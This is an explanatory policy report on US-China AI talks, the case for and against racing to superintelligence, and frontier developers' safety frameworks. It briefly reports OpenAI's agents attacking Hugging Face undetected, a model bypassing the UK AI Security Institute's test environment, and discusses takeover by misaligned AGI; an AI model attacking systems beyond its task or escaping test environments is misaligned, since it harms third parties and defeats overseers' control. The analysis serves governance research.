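In May China had reported an agreement that the White House did not confirm, and in November the United States reported one that China did not confirm. Each government may have reported the part of the conversation that suited it. Beijing likes to appear as a partner in world governance, and Bessent had just returned from a summit and needed to show results.

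Bessent's own wording also varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions, which is much narrower. He did not define human involvement in either version, so it could mean an officer approving a list of targets in a few seconds or spending an hour checking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. The American armed forces have similar ambitions. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

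The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the written Lima statement, but it is only oral. Armies make far more decisions about conventional weapons than about nuclear ones, and when they use AI for the conventional ones, it is often to decide faster. Both armies would therefore have to give up much more to keep the newer promise, and without a text, either government could later interpret it more narrowly.

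### Sharing information without sharing a ranking

When CNBC asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win the race, Bessent replied that these were "two very different" matters. His answer is reasonable in principle, because two governments can exchange information about a danger as long as each considers it serious enough to make the exchange worthwhile. They need not agree that it is the worst danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

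Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States expects a loss of 60 from falling behind China, 25 from AI-enabled hacking and 15 from uncontrolled AI. China expects a loss of 60 from political unrest, 30 from hacking and 10 from uncontrolled AI. An incident channel would reduce each country's expected loss by 5, because its officials would recognise attacks and accidents sooner. It would also add 1 to that loss, because a warning reveals a weakness. Each country would still gain 4, so both should agree to the channel even though their main concerns differ.

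Suppose they also consider a joint pause in development, which would save each country 5 as well. The United States expects the pause to add 12 to its loss from falling behind. China expects a loss of 8, because the pause would fix the American lead in place. Both refuse, because the pause worsens something each government cares about more, whereas the channel barely affects those concerns. Both governments would still want the channel if it saved them only half as much, so their agreement to set one up is weak evidence of how they rank loss of control.

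Private companies have already made one such exchange. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, about the flaw, and Tencent's engineers quickly fixed it. Thorbecke takes this as a sign that Americans and Chinese can share information about risks. The case is encouraging, but the disclosure was easy because Calif gave up nothing by revealing the flaw. An intelligence agency that had found it first might have kept it secret and used it.

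A government could also use an alert to describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would need some way to check. The American government can only pass on what it knows, and in July even OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If companies obey that rule, Beijing may have more to share than Washington, but foreigners would find it harder to notice if Beijing withheld something.

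The two sides may also mean different things by an incident. Before the September summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. In China, national security includes ideological security. Unless negotiators agree on a definition first, Beijing might treat a wave of fake videos about Communist Party leaders as an urgent incident, while Washington might consider it a matter of free speech.

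Even hacking, which both governments fear, is less of a shared concern than it seems. Chen blamed American models for the danger to Chinese infrastructure, while Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from models that are mostly Chinese. Bessent's claim was wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. If each government blames the other's models for hacking, they may use the channel to make accusations instead of admitting accidents.

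### What each side gave up

The concessions up to the Shenzhen meeting were modest.

| | Accepted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A regular dialogue and an incident channel with its main rival | Chip controls, the aim of staying ahead, opposition to global rules |
| China | The same dialogue and channel, outside the United Nations | Rapid development, open-weight models, opposition to chip controls |

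Trump's administration had dismissed much of the talk about AI dangers, so a standing forum on them was a change. China still prefers the United Nations to lead on AI governance, but it also accepted direct talks. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange test methods, though they have not yet done so. That could be a larger concession for both, since a detailed account of how a government tests for hacking skill reveals something about what its models can do.

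The American position on chips hardly moved. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can legally obtain, and they need a US government licence to buy it. Bessent said they had ordered few, and he thought China was trying to build its own supply, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Agree on Human Control for AI Military Decisions*. If he is right, permission to buy H200s has been worth little to Beijing, and the controls have given it more reason to make its own chips. American developers also complain that Chinese companies copy their models by training new ones on those models' answers. The AI terms the two governments have announced do not address this.

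Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Xi's government has also rejected a slowdown, and this is their firmest point of agreement for now.

### A new priority or a cheap hedge

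One interpretation is that both governments, and China's in particular, have come to take loss of control more seriously. The best evidence is China's domestic policy. Beijing issued its policy on agents in May and is preparing a binding standard, and it would have little reason to burden its own developers merely to impress foreign diplomats. Matt Sheehan told CBS News that the two countries could pursue "AI safety in parallel", with each reducing the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. China's work on agents already appears to fit this approach.

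The other reading is that both governments are taking an easy precaution. A channel requires little of either side and could prevent a war that neither wants, so even a government that thought an uncontrolled AI very unlikely would want a channel. Holding talks also makes both governments look responsible at a time when researchers and voters are worried. On this reading, the dialogue is not evidence that either government would accept a loss in the competition for the sake of safety.

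The hedge explains the talks better, because neither side has yet given up anything it valued highly in them. The domestic evidence supports a more limited version of the first reading. Loss of control has probably risen on China's list, but there is no sign that it has overtaken political stability or economic development. Further summits, speeches and editions of the framework would do little to show which reading is right, since a government would produce them either way.

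Either government would show more clearly that it puts control of AI first if it accepted limits that set back its own developers. In China, the obvious test is whether regulators use the standard for agents to delay a leading company's model because it is hard to control, rather than because of its political output. Open-weight models would be a harder test, since nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it, and Chinese companies have built their strategy on releasing them. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's test environment. If Beijing held back the next model that did this, it would be putting control ahead of an industry it wants to promote. The American equivalent would be a binding limit on the strongest American models that Washington kept even when the limit narrowed the country's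 lead.

On military AI, a written list of the decisions that need human approval would mean more than another general promise, especially if both armies changed what they buy to match it. To write the list, officials would need concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and Liao told VOA that nobody has worked these out yet.

The incident channel could provide the clearest evidence, though the public might never see it. A government that used the channel to admit an accident before the other side had noticed would be accepting embarrassment for the sake of safety. It would be easier to observe how the channel fares during a dispute over something else, such as new chip controls. If either government suspended the alerts in protest, it would be treating them as a favour to its rival rather than as protection for itself.

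## The case for and against racing the rival first

Some people who worry that AI could escape human control also want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does. They think the country should win first and deal with the other dangers afterwards, because its lead would make them easier to handle. Critics reply that racing would make those dangers worse, and that winning may bring fewer benefits than it seems to.

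### What a lead is supposed to buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI and acquire it.

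Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose this view but first reconstruct it. They find that it usually rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon;
- whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely;
- a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage;
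- a rival is already racing or probably will.

If all four hold, coming second could be irreversible. An authoritarian government with superintelligence might be able to watch, manipulate and coerce people so effectively that its rule would never end. A country that finished first with poor safety measures might at least have a chance to improve them.

A lead could also give developers time to work on safety. If American developers were 12 months ahead, they could stop advancing for six months to work on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and still finish first. With a one-month lead, the same pause would put China ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead in this way during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. He wanted Washington to then use its strength to establish an international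 safety regime.

Supporters can also argue that slowing down might do little for safety research. Researchers may need to study very capable systems, because methods that work on weak systems can fail on strong ones. They may also need those systems to help with the research. If so, a slower race would also delay safety work.

### The break-even condition

In the example with fixed losses at the start of this reference, the government did not know which danger was worse. Here the question is how much racing changes the probability of each. Let *q* be the gain in the chance of finishing first, which is also the fall in the rival's chance, and let *d* be the added chance of a catastrophe. Racing reduces the expected loss only if

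*q* × (loss if the rival wins) > *d* × (loss from catastrophe)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 0.2 and the two losses are 40 and 100. Racing then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8 and adds an expected loss of 100*d*, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is below 0.08. If racing adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the country gains 3 overall, and if it adds ten points, the country loses 2.

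The condition also shows what someone must believe to race. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and 20 to the chance of winning, the rival's victory must be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. If racing adds only 10 points to the chance of winning, the rival's victory must be worse than the catastrophe, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might accept such a gamble. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that a government would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

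### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with *d*. They accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still think racing would be a mistake, because AI could cause a catastrophe (at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad) in several ways. A misaligned AGI could take over. A person or group could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. A rapid series of disruptions could weaken institutions until they collapsed. People could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could steer society any more, even though each system followed its instructions.

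These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one doesn't rule out the others, and small increases in each can add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening if nobody races. The chance of at least one is then about 22.6%. If racing raises each chance to 7%, the chance of at least one rises to about 30.4%. That is an increase of 7.8 points, just under the 8-point limit in the break-even example.

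The result depends on the five dangers being independent. If they always occurred together, the same increases would add only two points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that some dangers may even become more likely as others become less likely, since an AGI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over but more useful to a would-be dictator.

Their objection to buying time is stronger because it doesn't depend on particular numbers. A pause spent on alignment research would address only the first of the five dangers. The others also require laws, institutions and agreements, such as one between China and the United States that the loser of a race will not start a war. Legislatures and diplomats cannot speed up this work as easily as engineers can speed up software, and the secrecy of a race would make public debate harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly concede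 that a winner might have powerful AI to help, but the winner would still reach the most dangerous period with less of the political work done.

Racing could also make alignment research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests to detect when a model is becoming too dangerous to develop further, and a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from the warning. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. This matters less if AI systems do most of the research, because they could work faster too. But competition would give developers a reason to use those systems to make AI more capable instead. OpenAI reportedly never gave its alignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

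### How much first place is worth

The race-first argument also depends on *q* being large and a rival's victory being terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question both by asking what would make a country dominant. A country might only need to reach a certain level of AI first, or it might need to be far ahead of everyone else. In the second case, a country whose AI was at level 30 on some scale might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

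A large lead in AI would be hard to keep. Followers can train their own models on the leading model's answers, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level could resist a determined attack by a well-resourced state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that could not catch up might sabotage the leader's data centres. A clear lead in software might not quickly become a military lead, since a country still needs factories to produce drones and other weapons in large numbers.

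An intelligence explosion could widen the gap between countries before anyone had time to steal the model or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the resulting AI, and a country cannot dominate others with an AI it does not control. This makes dominance less likely but still possible, and an advocate of racing could say that it is very important to avoid even a small chance of permanent foreign rule.

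Aschenbrenner's plan also requires more than winning the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Throughout, its leaders would have to care enough about safety to give up some of their lead for it, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. The White House accord asks companies to monitor the alignment of their models but does not oblige anyone to give up part of a lead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator, so the United States might avoid foreign domination but still see power concentrated at home.

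*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven things a US government project to win the race would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, keep control of its AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If the project had a 90% chance of succeeding at each task, and the tasks were independent, its chance of succeeding at all seven would be only 48%. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they would presumably give lower odds. But even if alignment is fairly easy, the project would still have to succeed at the other six tasks.

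If first place brings wealth instead of domination, the winner might not keep its advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to a marathon. Accidents and disruption use up some of the benefits, so a country that adopts AI later but manages it better could overtake the country that developed it first. For example, if the leader gains 60 units a year after subtracting losses from accidents, and a more careful country starts two years later but gains 80 a year, the second country's total would catch up eight years after the leader began. Aschenbrenner could answer that a dominant leader would not let other countries catch up. Jackson's argument therefore matters mainly if the critics are right that AGI will not bring domination.

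### War, and whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race. The United States could lose, the competition could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They consider loss of control the worst but spend much of their paper on war, which could destroy the United States and its rival even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot reliably measure what an AI system can do. Two countries might therefore each expect to win a war and refuse to back down. Each might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these AI capabilities. But a government that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were in danger might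 still be quick to use them in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might also automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly did.

Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war is likely at present. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take a similar risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself rapidly. Taiwan, which China claims, also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to an existing dispute.

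They think there is still time to avoid a race, because secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the idea of an AI race, as concluding that nearly all of the idea was created and spread by people and organisations linked to the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry and could gain from policies that favour faster development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to win above all else would be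 very unlikely to do.

This evidence is persuasive about China's public policy but cannot rule out a secret programme. How much it shows also depends on what counts as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. China could develop AI very quickly to help its economy, as its government says it wants to, without racing in this sense. An American planner might reply that China could reach superintelligence either way. That is a reason to monitor China's capabilities as well as its aims, but it would not make a race inevitable.

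### When the rival reacts

The break-even condition treats catastrophe as a single outcome and leaves out harm to allies, who had no say in the decision. Its most serious omission is the rival's reaction, which can change both *q* and *d*. The next table keeps the losses of 40 and 100 and uses invented values for the rest.

| What the rival does | *q* | *d* | Loss avoided by racing | Loss added by racing | Better choice |
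|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back in any case | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8 | 5 | Race |
| Races only if the other country does | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 10 | Hold back |
| Races in any case | 0.40 | 0.04 | 16 | 4 | Race |

If a country starts racing and its rival responds by joining in, the country loses most of the advantage of racing and the danger grows. Holding back is much worse for the country if the rival will race anyway, because the rival would probably win. Racing also adds less danger in that case, since the rival has already created most of it. If these are the only two possibilities, the country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival would race only in response is above 60%.

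Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can be certain a rival will race whatever happens, and that an American decision to race would help persuade China that it had to compete. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain. They present the disagreement as a game between two countries, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Race-first view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
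|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The first set of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. In the second set, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too (5 instead of 3), but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The problem is then a lack of trust, which reliable information about the other side could solve.

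Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the order of the payoffs by judgement, and only that order is meant to matter. They lowered the value of racing alone because they doubt that winning the race brings domination, and raised the value of mutual restraint because they expect countries to cooperate on safety. Rejecting either judgement can restore the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3, a country would want to race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back.

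### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain a rival without racing or trusting it. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that no one will attack if retaliation is certain. States could support it for different reasons, since one might fear domination by a rival and another might fear that the rival's AI would escape.

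The main objection is that the threat of sabotage could become far more dangerous as AI projects become better protected. Sabotage works only if a rival can see and reach a project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to improve their security, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage then stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might fire them at the wrong data centre after a mistaken intelligence report, and the other country might respond with nuclear weapons.

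Barnett and Scher say the stable range could be narrow, because security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. Even OpenAI was slow to realise its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

Deterrence also has a credibility problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looked harmless. The threat would become more believable once a project was clearly close to superintelligence, but by then there might be little time for anything except an attack. Deterrence would also probably only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and chips may eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

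Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless do not rule out deterrence. A race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence would raise it more. A delay could be valuable if governments used it to agree on rules and ways to check compliance, although threats of sabotage might make agreement harder.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety always builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

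A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, the same two losses as in the break-even condition, so losses of 40 and 100 give an enmity of 0.4.

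Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the probability of disaster, an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

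*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
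|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make disaster more likely in these examples, while less enmity or a greater role for skill makes it less likely. Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because this removes two reasons to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

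When all teams have full information, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore increases safety, which supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. But the model doesn't show that racing would produce a large lead, because its teams receive their capability by chance and cannot increase it by spending more or starting earlier.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a similar model to states competing over a dangerous military technology. States again trade safety for performance, and they know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. But learning about a rival can make the race either safer or more dangerous, because states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close have reason to compete harder.

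The difference seems to come from assumptions about how likely a small lead is to win the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary this assumption and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead raises the chance of victory by more.

An invented example shows why. Two teams have enmity of 0.4, so each values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.6 and a disaster at 0. Both have set safety at 0.8, and one is slightly behind. It could move slightly ahead by cutting its safety to 0.7. If the higher score always wins, the cut raises its expected value from 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 0.7, so it makes the cut. If the cut only raised its chance of winning from 45% to 55%, its expected value would fall from about 0.62 to 0.60, so it would keep its safety at 0.8.

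The result matters for the exchange of test methods American officials expect to have with China. If a small lead in AI is decisive, learning that the other side is close could encourage each country to cut back on safety. If it is not, the two countries can share more at less risk. Aschenbrenner's premises imply that a small lead would be decisive, at least near the end of the race, so on his view both the value of winning and the danger of competing would be high.

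### The cruxes

The likelihood of losing control affects the decision mainly through *d*, the amount by which racing increases it. Surveys usually measure estimates of the total risk instead. In the Delphi study, experts thought that mitigation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by about eight percentage points. If racing simply meant doing without that mitigation, *d* would be 0.08, the break-even value in the example. But the experts also counted disasters much smaller than extinction, so the figure cannot settle the question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of how self-interested countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause carries none. With *q* at 0.2, racing would then be the better choice only if a rival's victory was more than three-quarters as bad as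 the catastrophe.

Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, or that developers would take the same precautions in a race, will put *d* close to zero and may reasonably want to race. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence will not want to race unless they consider defeat almost as bad as extinction. Tests on current models can narrow this disagreement but may not end it, because a much more capable system might not behave the same way.

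The two sides also disagree about how long a lead lasts. Trump has put the American lead at about a year. If rivals can copy or steal a leading model within months, the leader will have little extra time for safety work. But a Chinese victory would then be temporary too, which makes coming second less harmful. The strongest case for racing therefore depends on a lead being easy to lose before someone builds superintelligence and impossible to lose afterwards. An intelligence explosion might have this effect. Without one, advocates of racing would have to explain why a technology that spreads so easily today would stop spreading.

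Whether rivals match restraint depends partly on how people behave, which Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested with 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

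Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafely if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. Both findings came from unplanned analyses. In addition, setbacks in the game fell only on the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival too, and governments do not decide like individuals playing for small stakes. Still, the results fit the idea that one side's racing prompts the other to race better than the idea that each side decides independently.

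Formal models give some conditions under which a rival might hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the two countries are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. But in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, every equilibrium may be a race to ruin if firms doubt that their rivals are rational. If the same is true of states, then to avoid a race, Washington and Beijing would each have to prefer restraint and believe that the other understood the danger.

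The leading country could also offer its rival benefits in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, it works for some sizes of gap between the two countries but not others. The United States might, for example, offer China advanced medical or scientific AI if China agreed not to build systems that improve themselves. China would need confidence that the benefits would continue, and the United States would need a way to check Chinese data centres.

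Some safety measures are worth sharing even if the rival gives nothing back. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment for the same reason. Sharing them might help a rival build powerful AI sooner, so it makes sense only for a country that fears an uncontrolled rival system more than a controlled one.

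## What AI developers treat as the main danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for the most serious dangers of their own models. Each company names the capabilities it watches for and the precautions it will take when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union draw on these frameworks, but the companies still set their own thresholds. A framework is better evidence of a developer's main concern than a speech by its chief executive, because a framework can delay a product.

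### How a danger becomes a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit procedure. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria:

- plausible, meaning that someone can describe how advanced AI would lead to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that tests can show how close a model is to enabling the harm;
- severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
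- net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

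OpenAI's criteria favour dangers that arrive suddenly and that engineers can test for. Job loss would probably fail the last criterion, however large it became. A gradual handover of decisions to AI systems would be hard to measure, and no test of a model can show whether its owner will use it to dominate a market or a country. OpenAI can reasonably say that a framework for testing models is the wrong tool for such problems, but its list omits them and so is not a complete ranking of AI threats.

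### Three lists compared

The other two companies use similar methods but track different dangers. The table compares OpenAI's list with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
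| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Dropped in 2026 | Under research, no longer tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI that acts against its operators | Added in 2026 | Under research, with some required safeguards | Tracked together with AI research |

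The three companies agree most closely on biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the laboratory work without people.

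Developers agree much less about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. It would rely instead on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and on investigations of influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI, which had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research.

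Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of dangers five months after OpenAI removed it from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the new threshold as a model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI still assesses manipulation for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, a longer list than the one it uses for its own decisions.

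AI research is on every list because a model that speeds it up could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is lower in one respect, since it requires only that the pace of progress double. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, their models' effective computing power grows 9 times larger. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times larger in a year. Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. If AI did most of the research but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant, the pace would not have doubled. A model could still cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive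 cost.

None of the companies tracks the rival-state threat as a separate danger. Their frameworks treat states mainly as actors who might steal a model or as unusually capable users. Anthropic's document briefly covers concentration of power. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers restrict and monitor their own staff, including the chief executive, so that no insider can use the model to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation is for the whole industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all important AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour.

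### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can qualify for the label in cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

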